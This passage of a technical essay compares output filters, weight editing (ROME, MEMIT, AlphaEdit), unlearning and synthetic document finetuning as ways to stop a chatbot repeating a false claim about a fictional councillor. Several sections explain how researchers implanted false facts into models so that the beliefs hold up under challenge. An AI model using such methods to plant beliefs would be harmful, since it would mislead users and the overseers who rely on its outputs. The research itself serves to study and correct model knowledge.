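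How much true information a name block withholds depends on how much there is to say about the person. Blocking the name of Holmen, a private individual, would have withheld little before the complaint made the news, while blocking Hood's and Turley's names withheld information about their public careers. Turley complained that "You can either be seen falsely as a felon or be unseen entirely". Techdirt thought that blocking names might be the cheapest way to avoid legal threats but would not scale. The David Mayer case supports this, since each blocked name may withhold information about many people who share it.

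### A correction that word matching would have blocked

Blocking a name only when it appears near a damaging word would be a natural improvement, but it could still block truthful corrections, as the Munich publishers' case against Google shows. The faulty AI Overviews had appeared when someone searched for the publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", a combination that Google's autocomplete suggested to people who typed in the name. Later overviews for the same search said that the publisher should not be confused with a dubious firm mentioned in similar contexts.

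This correction answers the searcher's question about as well as one sentence can, but like the false version, it puts the publisher's name next to an accusation. A filter that blocked the name near "scam" or "dubious" would have stopped both versions, and one that also checked the search terms would have stopped every overview for that search.

Showing no overview would not have restored the publisher's reputation. Both faulty overviews cited a law firm's warning about other companies, and a searcher who got no overview might have opened that page and made the same mistake as Google's software.

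Google told the court that machine learning had changed the text. We can't tell from that whether anyone had written a rule for this case. Either way, the change shows that a system can answer the dangerous question correctly, and a good filter has to let such answers through.

### How often classifiers confuse mention with use

Gligorić and colleagues measured how often language models make this mistake. They collected 1,826 pairs, each with a hateful or misleading statement and a reply opposing it. Experts wrote the replies to hate speech, while the replies to misinformation were either real social media posts or written by recruited participants. The replies repeated parts of the statements they opposed, and the longest run of shared words averaged 3.4 words.

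When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether a text used misinformation or only mentioned it, the model mistook 23.4% of the replies for uses. When they asked whether the text *was* misinformation, it wrongly flagged only 10.2% of the replies but missed 8.0% of the misleading statements, about twice as many as with the first question. GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged 22.1% of the replies. A small classifier trained to detect fake news flagged 97.9% of them, which suggests that it recognised little more than the topic.

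The two kinds of mistake tended to occur together. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had mistaken for uses, compared with 4.5% of the others. Gligorić and colleagues conclude that failing to recognise a mention leads to the wrong verdict, though some replies may be hard to classify in both respects. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because those two rates, weighted by how often GPT-4 confused mention with use, imply an overall rate of wrong flags of about 7%, lower than the 9 to 10% reported elsewhere in the paper.

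Among replies to misinformation, GPT-4 mistakenly flagged a quarter of those with quotation marks and 9.8% of those without. The first figure is rough, since the percentages and test statistics imply that only about 20 replies had quotation marks, but it still gives operators reason to include many quotations when testing a filter.

Replies containing words such as "vaccine" and "mRNA" were also more likely to be flagged, while replies that called something "fake" or "lies" tended to pass. Chatbots usually correct people politely, so "There is no record of a conviction" may be more likely to be flagged than "the conviction story is a pack of lies", although it is the better answer. With hate speech, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12.2% of the replies that defended Jewish people and none of those that defended disabled people, so an operator can't assume that a false positive rate measured on one subject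 will hold for another.

The hate speech detectors in the *HateCheck* study had the same weakness, and their training data may be part of the cause. Gligorić and colleagues note that researchers often collect examples by searching for keywords and then ask people whether the text contains hateful language. A reply that quotes an insult does contain hateful language, so it can be mislabeled in the training data. People who label answers about Voss should instead decide whether each answer asserts that the conviction happened.

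#### Teaching the difference

The researchers then tried to improve GPT-4 by changing only its instructions. They explained the difference between use and mention, added worked examples, or did both and told the model to reason step by step. The table gives the results for misinformation.

| Instructions | Replies wrongly flagged | Misleading statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 10.2% | 8.0% |
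| With an explanation | 7.3% | 10.4% |
| With worked examples | 5.3% | 13.9% |
| With both, and step-by-step reasoning | 4.2% | 10.4% |

The full version removed 59% of the false alarms on misinformation and 83% of those on hate speech. Gligorić and colleagues call the loss in detection marginal, and the share of misleading statements detected fell by only 2.4 percentage points. But the share missed rose by almost a third, which matters more to someone in Voss's position. On a day with 1,000 truthful mentions and 100 false answers, the change would let through 60 more truthful answers and two or three more false ones, which many operators would accept but Voss might not.

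Current judges should do better than these figures. GPT-4 is old, and it had to decide whether a statement was misinformation in general, while a judge for Voss is given the one false claim and a description of what counts as asserting it. The judge in *Cordon-MAS* had a similarly narrow task and nearly always agreed with people. Still, a judge may not be able to get every case right. Gligorić and colleagues did not have people classify the same texts, but they cite earlier work in which even people had trouble telling a mentioned fact from a stated opinion.

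### Whether rewriting makes false alarms cheap

An operator might reply that false alarms matter only because the filter blocks answers. If it instead rewrote them or added corrections, a truthful answer flagged by mistake would still reach the user in some form.

This is a strong argument, and a simple calculation shows why. Let p be the probability that a draft asserts the target claim, L the harm done by releasing a false answer, and B the harm done by blocking a truthful one. Blocking is better than releasing the draft when

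p × L > (1 − p) × B

which is the same as p > B / (B + L). Suppose that releasing a false answer is nine times as bad as blocking a truthful one, so L = 9 and B = 1. The filter should then block any draft that is more than 10% likely to assert the claim.

Now suppose that needlessly rewriting a truthful answer does a tenth as much harm as blocking it, and that rewriting fails to remove the claim one time in ten. Rewriting is then better than releasing the draft once p exceeds about 1.2%, and better than blocking it until p reaches 50%. The operator could let clearly harmless drafts through, rewrite a broad middle group and block only the drafts that probably assert the claim. Fewer answers would be lost, and recall would rise because the filter could act on drafts that it previously had to release.

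The numbers are invented, and the calculation needs a judge whose probabilities are well calibrated. The calculation also leaves out a benefit of rewriting. Someone who asks about Voss and gets an error message learns nothing and may suspect that the chatbot is hiding a scandal. A rewritten answer can explain who reported the bribery.

The weak point is the assumption that a needless rewrite does little harm. Suppose a user asks for a translation of a newspaper article that quotes the rumour about Voss in order to refute it. If the filter removes the rumour, the translation is no longer accurate, and the user may never find out, whereas a refusal would at least be visible. The same problem arises with summaries, proofreading and any other task in which the user needs to know what somebody else wrote. For all of these, it is safer to leave the text unchanged and add a note after it.

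Rewriting can also damage an ordinary answer. If an editor deletes the sentence that states the rumour but keeps "This is false", the reader can't tell what is false. If it changes "Voss's evidence helped to convict Dana Hale of taking bribes" to "Nobody was convicted of taking bribes", it turns a true sentence into a false one.

Editing does not always prevent refusals either. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tested a model that edited finished answers to remove sensitive connections between facts. For each case, the editor received 24 answers, the task, the recipient and a description of what the answer was allowed to reveal. It suppressed the unwanted disclosures, but answers to legitimate tasks contained more refusals after editing. The editor did not have the particular facts it was supposed to remove, so it had to be cautious about a whole category of information.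 An editor for the Voss claim would have the exact falsehood and a true account to replace it, which should make such caution less necessary, but it might still withhold some good answers.

Adding a correction changes a draft the least, so it suits drafts that are probably truthful, but it is a poor remedy for a false answer. A reader who finds "Voss served two years for bribery" followed by "no court convicted Voss of anything" has to guess which sentence to believe. A correction can do some harm even below a truthful answer. A user who asked only about Voss's views on parking will read that Voss was never convicted of bribery and wonder why the chatbot brought it up. The operator should therefore add the correction only when the conversation has already turned to the trial or the rumour.

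## Changing the model's weights so that it stops making the claim

An output filter has to catch the Voss claim every time the model drafts it. If the operator could change the weights so that the model drafted the true story instead, the operator wouldn't need a filter for this claim, and no truthful answers would be blocked by mistake. Researchers have tried rewriting the few weights that seem to hold a fact, training a model to stop producing certain text, and training it on many documents that teach the correct fact. Each method can change the answer to the question used in the edit or the training, but the operator needs the change to hold however a user asks about Voss and however the model words its answer.

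### Finding the weights that hold a fact

The best-known editing method is ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a model retrieves a fact. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and at each layer every token has a list of numbers that the next layer updates. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about 1,000 prompts like "The Space Needle is in downtown". They scrambled the numbers for the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored the original numbers at one token and one layer at a time and measured how much of the lost probability returned.

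Restoring a single list in the middle of the stack, at the last token of the name, brought back 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward part of the layers, which processes each token separately. Meng and colleagues concluded that these parts retrieve facts about a subject once the model has read its name. For Mara Voss, that would happen at the token "Voss".

### The ROME update

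The feed-forward part ends by multiplying a list of numbers k by a matrix W. ROME treats k as a key that represents the subject, and the result Wk as a value that represents the information W stores about that subject. To change a fact, ROME computes a new value v and adjusts W so that Wk equals v.

To find k, the program puts the name after 50 short random texts, runs the model on each and averages the numbers at the name's last token. To find v, it searches for a list that makes the model complete a prompt with the new answer while leaving its completions of "Mara Voss is a" much as they were. The new matrix is

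W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, so C records which patterns are common among keys. C⁻¹ is its inverse, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. A row times a column gives a single number, so the denominator of Λ is a single number, and it cancels when the new matrix is applied to k:

W'k = Wk + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀk = Wk + (v − Wk) = v

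For any other key q, the result changes by a fraction s of the same amount:

W'q = Wq + s(v − Wk), where s = (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Suppose keys have only two numbers, the first for being a local politician and the second for something specific to Voss. Voss's key is (1, 1), and the key of Dana Hale, the colleague who really took bribes, is (1, 0). Without C in the formula, s would be 1/2, and Hale would get half the change meant for Voss. But many people on Wikipedia are politicians, so C might have 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k is (1/9, 1), and s falls to 1/10. Including C makes the change depend more on what is unusual about Voss.

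We can also use the fraction s to predict which rewordings an edit will cover. Any question that contains "Mara Voss" produces nearly the same key, so s is close to 1. "The member for Harbour Ward" ends in a different token and may produce a rather different key, and the model could then still retrieve the old fact.

The edit also works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" need separate edits. If a user asks "Which councillor was convicted of taking bribes?", the edit has no Voss key to act on until the model produces the name. The operator would need a second edit that makes Hale the answer.

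Another difficulty is that ROME replaces one answer with another, and "no conviction" does not naturally complete "Mara Voss was convicted of". The operator has to find a prompt with a short true answer, such as "At the bribery trial, Mara Voss was the", and change the model's answer from "defendant" to "witness".

### Editing many facts

A company with one complaint can use ROME, but a company with thousands needs something else. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, changes many facts at once by adding

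Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

to W. The columns of K₁ are the keys of the facts to be changed, and R is the difference between the values the operator wants and those the model now retrieves. C₀ plays the same part as C in ROME, multiplied by a factor that sets how strongly to protect existing facts. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six of them in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

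According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference between ROME and MEMIT is that ROME requires the new fact to hold exactly, while MEMIT only minimises the total error over new and old facts. With a single new fact, MEMIT's formula moves the value at one layer only a/(1 + a) of the way to its target, where a = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. If a is 9, that is 90% of the way. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues found that ROME did better than MEMIT on paraphrases when there were only a few edits, and they suspect this is because ROME requires the new fact to hold exactly.

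Complaints also arrive one after another, and each new edit can disturb earlier ones. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied edits to GPT-J one at a time. The model's answers about similar subjects got steadily worse, and it lost some earlier edits, though just over a third as many with MEMIT as with ROME.

AlphaEdit tries to prevent this. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and compute a matrix P for which PK₀ = 0. They then add ΔP to W instead of Δ, so that

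(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and the protected facts retrieve the same values as before. In the example with two numbers, protecting Hale's key (1, 0) means that the change can use only the second number. Hale then gets none of it, while Voss's key can still retrieve a new value.

In practice the protection is approximate. Few directions in the space of keys are completely unused, so the program treats those that the protected facts hardly use as unused. It also protects only the facts in the sample, which probably doesn't include any about a local councillor.

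### What the usual scores measure

Researchers usually measure an edit's success on the prompt used to make it, its success on paraphrases of that prompt, and the share of answers about similar subjects, or neighbours, that stay correct. CounterFact, the test collection that came with ROME, contains 21,919 facts, each with two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighbours. For Voss, the neighbours would be people who really were defendants, and the test would be whether the model still prefers "defendant" for them.

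The table shows CounterFact scores in percent. The edits replace true facts with false ones, so the unedited models should score low in the first two columns.

| Model and number of edits | Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, one | None | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| | Ordinary training on the new fact | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
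| GPT-J, 10,000 | ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| | MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, 2,000 in sequence | None | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| | ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

ROME's score of 99.1% on paraphrases of a single edited fact looks like excellent recall. Ordinary training on the new fact did almost as well on paraphrases but ruined nearly all the model's answers about similar subjects. An operator who trained a chatbot this way on "Voss was the witness" might find that it calls every defendant a witness.

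However, an edit counts as successful here if the new answer is more probable than the old one, so a model that scores 99.1% could still give the old answer more than 1% of the time. For example, a model that gave "witness" a probability of 51% and "defendant" 49% would pass, yet it would make the false claim in almost half of its answers. Meng and colleagues also report the average gap between the two probabilities, which for ROME on paraphrases was 74.1 percentage points. The old answer could therefore have had an average probability of up to 13%, though it was probably lower because other words also take some of the probability.

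Because each score compares two probabilities, random preferences would produce a score near 50%. After 10,000 edits with ROME, all three scores are near 50%. AlphaEdit did far better than the older methods after 2,000 edits, but about a fifth of all answers about neighbours still changed from right to wrong, despite the protection.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated these tests and got nearly the same scores on the original models. Among newer models, AlphaEdit scored 99.8% on the edited prompts and 88.8% on paraphrases with Qwen2.5-3B, but below 50% with both Phi-3 and Gemma 2. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the layers in Phi-3 and Gemma 2 are arranged in ways that break the method's assumptions. An operator therefore can't assume that an editing method that works on one version of a chatbot will work on the next.

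The damage grew with more edits. After 5,000 edits, the success rate on edited prompts fell to 48 or 49% on all four models tested. On GPT-J it was back at 97.8% after 10,000 edits, and nobody has explained why. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1. The edited models also wrote incoherent text even when their probability scores looked fine. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't determine whether the cause was the editing or a fault in the published software.

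### Edited models writing whole answers

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested edits in a way much closer to how people use chatbots. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly, edited in the right answers one at a time, and asked the questions again. Six methods had an average success rate of 38.5% on Llama 2 7B, whereas earlier studies had reported rates of about 96%.

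That average includes two methods, GRACE and WISE, that add a separate memory and leave the original weights unchanged. GRACE succeeded 1.2% of the time and WISE 21.6%. The other four methods averaged 52%, and ROME reached 58.5%.

Much of the gap comes from how the earlier tests produced their answers. The testing software gave the model the correct beginning of the answer at every step, so one wrong token could not lead to another. It also cut each answer off at the length of the correct one. When Yang and colleagues let Llama 3 8B write until it stopped by itself, ROME's success rate on a sample of 3,000 questions fell from 95.4% to 47.8%. With an instruction before the question, as in most real systems, the rate fell from 78.3% to 55.6%.

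The edited models often gave the right answer and then continued the sentence. One answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". For Voss, the equivalent would be "Voss was the witness at the bribery trial and was sentenced to two years". A test that stopped at "witness" would pass this answer, although a filter should block it.

Paraphrased questions lowered success further. On the full question set for Llama 3 8B, ROME succeeded on 69.1% of the original questions and 57.0% of the paraphrases. The older scoring method gave 98.7% and 86.5%.

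These failures include answers that were garbled or wrong in some new way, so their rate is not a miss rate for the Voss claim. For example, "Voss was the judge" would count as a failure even though it doesn't accuse anyone of taking bribes. The models were also small by current standards. Still, a method that answers only 57% of paraphrased questions correctly is far below the 99.9% that an operator might want.

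In a further test, Yang and colleagues made 1,000 successive edits to each of three models. ROME's success rate fell to 0.1% on all three. The best of the six methods tested, a form of ordinary training restricted to part of the model, averaged 40.5% but badly damaged answers to unrelated questions. The test did not include AlphaEdit.

### Consequences that do not follow

A weight edit has to stop stronger versions of the claim too. For example, an edit that concerns only Voss's role at the trial would also have to change the model's answers to questions about prison.

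In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) used 5,000 edits to test whether changing one fact also changes the facts that depend on it and leaves others intact. If an edit gives someone a new sibling, for example, the model should also list that person as the new sibling's sibling, and its answer about the professions of the person's siblings should change. The edit should also apply when a question uses another name for the person. The model should still list the person's other siblings and name the same mother.

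The researchers tried three editing methods on five models. The methods usually changed the targeted fact but did poorly on most of these further tests. In the Voss case, an edited model could correctly answer "witness" but still give a release date when a user asks when Voss got out of prison. Larger models handled the consequences better, so current chatbots may do better too. Editing facts about well-known people led to more logical errors, perhaps because the model has more related facts that also need to change.

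An edit can also produce new falsehoods. When Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine. They warn that a model will keep guessing plausible details even after a successful edit. A model that has learned only that Voss was a witness might make up Voss's testimony.

### Unlearning

Unlearning starts from text that the model should no longer produce. The simplest version reverses ordinary training. If p is the probability that the model gives to the claim, ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss L = −ln p, which makes the claim more probable. Gradient ascent adjusts them in the opposite direction:

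θ_new = θ + η∇L

Here θ stands for the weights, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for the size of the step. The loss is 2.3 when p is 10%, 4.6 when p is 1% and 6.9 when p is 0.1%, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. The process therefore doesn't stop by itself, and running it too long can damage the rest of the model. Operators usually also train on ordinary text to limit the damage.

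Training a model not to make a claim in one wording can leave other wordings in place. Suppose that after "At the end of the trial, Voss was", the model gives "convicted" a probability of 60%, "found guilty" 20% and the true answer, "thanked for testifying", 20%. If training removes "convicted" and the other two keep their proportions, each rises to 50%. The chance of a false answer falls from 80% to 50%, but a test that checks only for "convicted" would show complete success. These numbers are invented, and real training also affects related wordings to some extent, but the example shows why the training text has to include many versions of the claim.

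The operator can avoid this problem by training the model on what to say instead of the false claim. One option is to train it to refuse questions about Voss. Like a name block, this withholds the true story along with the false one. The other option is to train it on many questions about Voss paired with correct answers, which makes the true account more probable and the false one less probable.

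Researchers worry that training a model on correct answers may make it more likely to make things up if the facts in those answers are unfamiliar to it. Newman (2025) found that training on verified facts reduced false statements in long answers less than training on model-written text that the models treated as true. A few hundred answers about one councillor are unlikely to affect the whole model much, but a company that trained in thousands of corrections would have to check whether the model was making more things up.

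#### Suppressed or forgotten

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, distinguish three possible results of unlearning: the model only stops producing the text, the internal associations behind the text weaken, or the model becomes equivalent to one never trained on the material. They conclude that no method they reviewed achieves the third. Gradient ascent does not reverse the original training and leaves most of the underlying associations in place, so people who try to recover suppressed material can often do so.

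Ordinary users asking about Voss aren't trying to recover the suppressed claim, so suppression would be enough if it covered every wording. But if the association between Voss and a conviction remains in the model, a question left out of the training may elicit the claim. Shankar and colleagues therefore consider weaker internal associations the minimum defence against invented claims.

They also think that unlearning is poorly suited to such claims, because there may be no training example to remove. The model may have combined several true texts about Voss, bribery and a conviction into a false statement that none of them contains. Even retraining it from scratch without those texts might not help. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model trained without any pictures of Spiderman might still produce something that looks like Spiderman, because it generalises from its other training data.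 Retraining could even make matters worse for Voss, because removing every page about the bribery trial would also remove the local report of who went to the authorities, leaving the model with even less information for answering questions about Voss.

### Teaching the true story through many documents

The most promising results come from adding information. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied synthetic document finetuning, in which a model learns a fact from thousands of texts that another model has written for the purpose. Their procedure has these steps:

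1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true, including its background and consequences.
2. Have a language model list kinds of documents in which the fact might appear, such as news articles and textbooks, and then ideas for particular documents of each kind.
3. Have it write the documents, criticise them and revise them.
4. Train the chatbot on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

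For Voss, the description would explain how the councillor discovered the bribery, reported it and testified. The documents might include council minutes, interviews, a chapter on whistleblowers and a quiz about local history. Generating 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each cost the researchers around $80, not counting the training.

Slocum and colleagues used the method to implant 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, and compared it with AlphaEdit and with instructions placed before the prompt. They asked about each fact directly and gave the model tasks in which the fact mattered without being mentioned. For example, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F had to write software for a smart oven. An equivalent task for Voss would be writing a short biography for the council's website.

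Training on documents changed the answers in both kinds of test, except for some absurd facts, such as a different law of gravity. The new beliefs mostly survived when the researchers told the model that it had been trained on something false, or had another model argue against the fact over four rounds. Instructions worked well at first but often failed when challenged in these ways. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting only part of a fact.

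AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage because the researchers had to break each long description into short statements. They gave it several versions of each statement, but adding versions didn't consistently improve its results. An operator therefore probably can't fix a narrow edit by adding another edit for every rewording.

#### How many documents, and what kind

The model usually learned the new facts after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Paraphrases of one description worked about as well as varied documents when the researchers asked about the fact directly, but much worse when the model had to apply it. Paraphrases might therefore be enough for "Was Voss convicted?", but a question about who could chair the council's ethics committee would need varied documents.

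Consistent documents that stated the fact clearly were more effective than realistic ones. Whether a document cited real institutions, fictional ones or none made no difference. This is convenient for an operator but a little worrying, since it suggests that a model may learn a falsehood as readily from gossip sites as from a newspaper.

The probability that the model assigned to a fact before training also predicted fairly well how firmly established the fact was afterwards. That favours Voss, because a councillor reporting bribery is plausible and the model has probably seen little text about the case. The experiments replaced true facts with false ones, and teaching a model the truth about an obscure person should be easier.

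The operator has to be careful with denials, because they could make the model more likely to repeat the false claim. A document that repeats "Voss was never convicted of taking bribes" trains the model to produce "convicted of taking bribes" after "Voss was never". Many of the same weights also produce the sentence without "never", so some of the effect might carry over. It seems safer to build most documents around what Voss did and include just enough denials for the model to answer a direct question. Testing the model on new questions would show whether the denials had made the false claim more likely.

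The experiments did show a different side effect, in which models trained only on the synthetic documents sometimes mentioned the new fact when answering questions that had little to do with it. A user who asked about parking in Harbour Ward might get a paragraph about the bribery trial. Mixing in ordinary web pages reduced the problem, as did putting a marker in front of each synthetic document and leaving the marker out of the training.

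None of this shows how often the old claim would still appear. Slocum and colleagues reported how many answers fitted the new fact better than the old one, excluding answers that did not clearly fit either. Some models were also inconsistent. One that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text. Similarly, a model trained on the true story might tell it when asked about Voss but still repeat the claim of a conviction when asked to summarise several councillors' careers.

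### When the falsehood is not in the weights

All these methods assume that the false claim comes from something the model has learned. If the model is only guessing, there may be no stored falsehood to edit or unlearn. Adding the truth could still work, because a model that has learned what happened at the trial is less likely to guess. Cohen and colleagues treat adding a missing fact as a separate kind of edit from replacing an old one.

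Changing the weights is least likely to help when the falsehood comes from a web page that the system has just looked up, as in Ashley MacIsaac's case. If a search for Voss returns an article about another councillor named Voss who was convicted of taking bribes, the model may attribute the conviction to the wrong person, however well it has learned the true story.

Indirect evidence suggests that the misleading page would often override the edit. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, the best way to change a model's answers, including those about the consequences of a new fact, was to state the fact in the prompt without changing the weights. If a sentence in the prompt can override what a model learned in its original training, it can probably also override a later edit. The operator would do better to remove the page from the search results or add a reliable account of the trial to the prompt.

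Training on documents might hold up better, since the models in Slocum and colleagues' experiments kept to their new facts even when another model argued against them. But too much of this resistance would be a problem if a court really did convict Voss of something next year, because the model might dismiss accurate news reports until the operator trained it again.

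## Filters and weight changes compared

An operator who can both filter a chatbot's answers and change its weights must choose one method or use both. The direct comparisons come from research on unlearning, which usually aims to stop a model from revealing anything about a subject. Every fact about the subject counts as forbidden, so these tests include no truthful mentions that a method should allow. They can still show how well each approach handles reworded questions and how much it damages other answers.

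### Simple filters against further training

In 2024, when most work on unlearning relied on further training, Thaker and colleagues tried much simpler measures on three existing tests.

One test asks 300 questions about Harry Potter, and GPT-4 rates how familiar each answer seems with the books. Instructing Llama 2 7B to answer as if it had never known the books halved its score, but 20 steps of further training lowered it more. With the instruction alone, the 13-billion-parameter version scored lower than the 7B model did after those 20 steps. The instruction also cut the 7B model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 58% to 19%, while 120 steps of further training cut it only to 56%.

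On TOFU, the test about fictional authors, an output filter with GPT-4 as the judge withheld 92 to 98% of answers about the authors on its list and let through more than 99% of the others. Researchers had found it hard to suppress answers about these authors through further training without making the model less useful, although the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

The last test, WMDP, has multiple-choice questions on hazardous science, so the filter had to check the question instead of the answer. The table shows accuracy in percent, and random guessing would give about 25%. RMU is a training method that scrambles a model's internal numbers when the model processes the targeted material.

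| | Hazardous biology | Hazardous chemistry | Ordinary virology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 45.8 | 52.4 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 45.8 | 25.9 | 57.1 |
| Question filter | 47.5 | 35.3 | 48.2 | 56.6 |

RMU suppressed hazardous biology far better than the filter, but it also did more damage, reducing performance on ordinary virology to the level of guessing. The better choice depends on how an operator weighs misses against false alarms.

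Thaker and colleagues point out that a filtered model's weights still hold the content, and that a filter may become slower and less accurate as its list grows. They also assumed that users can't download the model and wouldn't try to get around the filter, which fits the Voss problem.

### Newer comparisons

Later studies also tested filters alongside training methods. *GUARD* (2025), for example, compares output filtering with other methods. In *ICCU*, Pan and Wang (2026) tested a question filter that first compares embeddings and then has a language model read a few written rules. On Qwen3 14B, both the filter and gradient ascent reduced accuracy on hazardous biology from 80% to near the level of guessing. But gradient ascent also reduced accuracy on general knowledge from 75% to 24%, a nearly total loss. A training method designed for repeated requests kept it at 62%, and the filter kept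 it at 73%.

Pan and Wang also reworded and translated questions about ten TOFU authors. A classifier trained on English examples caught 94% of the paraphrases but only 15% of the Russian versions. Their own filter, which uses a multilingual embedding model, caught 94% of the paraphrases and 98% of the Russian versions, but it wrongly refused 8% of the other Russian questions. Like any prompt filter, it would also have little evidence to use in the Voss case.

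The comparison closest to the Voss problem is in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Their system, CURE, searches a list of forbidden facts for those closest to the draft answer. A small add-on to the model then checks whether the draft reveals any of them and rewrites it if so. They asked questions about 20 TOFU authors, both by name and indirectly. For example, they rephrased "What is the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father?" to ask about the father of a Taiwanese author known for books on leadership.

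The table shows how often answers from Llama 3.1 8B revealed a forbidden fact. It also gives a word-overlap score (1 is best) for answers about other authors. NPO and GradDiff are training methods that make the forbidden answers less probable.

| Method | Direct questions | Indirect questions | Other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 15.6% | 0.995 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 58.5% | 22.4% | 0.865 |
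| RMU | 4.0% | 14.6% | 0.991 |
| NPO | 8.5% | 3.2% | 0.486 |
| GradDiff | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.540 |
| CURE | 2.3% | 4.8% | 0.995 |

RMU almost eliminated leaks on direct questions but hardly changed the answers to indirect ones. NPO and GradDiff reduced leaks on both kinds but badly damaged answers about other authors. CURE avoided that damage and removed 98% of the leaks on direct questions and 69% on indirect ones. The instruction in the prompt made leaks on indirect questions more common than they were with no intervention.

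CURE had an advantage because its training included direct and indirect questions about other TOFU authors. Its answers also didn't have to be true. In one example, the original answer said a city's culture and history inspired an author, and CURE's version named the city's nightlife, markets and architecture instead. This counts as successful unlearning, but replacing "convicted of taking bribes" with "acquitted of taking bribes" would create a new false claim about Voss.

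CURE is instructed to leave an answer alone if it contradicts the forbidden fact, which is the right way to treat a denial. Kim and colleagues did not report how well it follows that rule. Their closest test required each method to suppress law while preserving jurisprudence. RMU lowered accuracy on jurisprudence from 62% to 46%, and CURE left it unchanged.

### Is unlearning a filter by another name?

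Bogen and colleagues argue that "unlearning" covers two goals, removal and suppression. Removal means that the targeted training data no longer affect the model, which in practice requires retraining without them. Suppression means that the model or the system around it is less likely to output the targeted content. They hold that most unlearning methods for generative models only suppress content, whether by adjusting the weights or by adding a filter. If so, an operator should judge both kinds of method by the answers that reach users, not by whether they change the model itself.

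One way to test this is to look for the supposedly unlearned facts inside the model. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, start with a model trained on all the TOFU authors. They replace its internal numbers at one layer with those of a model that never had the forbidden authors in its training, and measure how far the log-probability of the right answer falls. Then they do the same with numbers from an unlearned model. The share of the fact erased at that layer is

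erasure = drop with the unlearned model / drop with the model never trained on the fact

If the drops are 0.5 and 2, a quarter of the fact is gone and the rest can still be recovered. The final score averages this ratio over the layers that hold the fact, giving more weight to layers where the drop is larger.

To check the score, Lee and colleagues used it to tell 30 models trained on the forbidden authors from 30 that weren't. Given one model of each kind, the score ranked them correctly 97% of the time, compared with 72% for a measure based on the words in the answers. In models unlearned with eight methods, it detected remaining knowledge that other internal measures had missed. How deeply a method erased a fact also varied with the type of prompt. This supports Bogen and colleagues, although the models had only a billion parameters.

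RMU's results on indirect questions are consistent with this. *SoK* (2025), a review of the field, concludes that gradient ascent teaches a model to treat the targeted text as a signal to behave differently. If RMU works similarly, a question without the author's name may not trigger that behaviour. More generally, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that existing methods suppress the output but leave the knowledge in the model's internal numbers.

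Kim and colleagues' data also support Bogen and colleagues' converse point, that removal doesn't guarantee suppression. A model retrained without data on the 20 authors revealed forbidden facts in 24% of its answers to direct questions, a higher rate than with RMU or CURE. It could presumably guess the facts from similar authors. *SoK* describes suppression as sufficient for many real deployments.

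### Corrections kept outside the model

SERAC, which Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, is a hybrid of an edit and a filter. It stores corrections in a list and leaves the weights alone. An entry for Voss might be "What was Mara Voss's role at the bribery trial? Witness." For each question x, a classifier g estimates the probability that x falls within the scope of each correction z. The system picks the correction z* with the highest probability and answers

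- with a small separate model that reads z* and x, if g(z*, x) ≥ 0.5
- with the original model otherwise.

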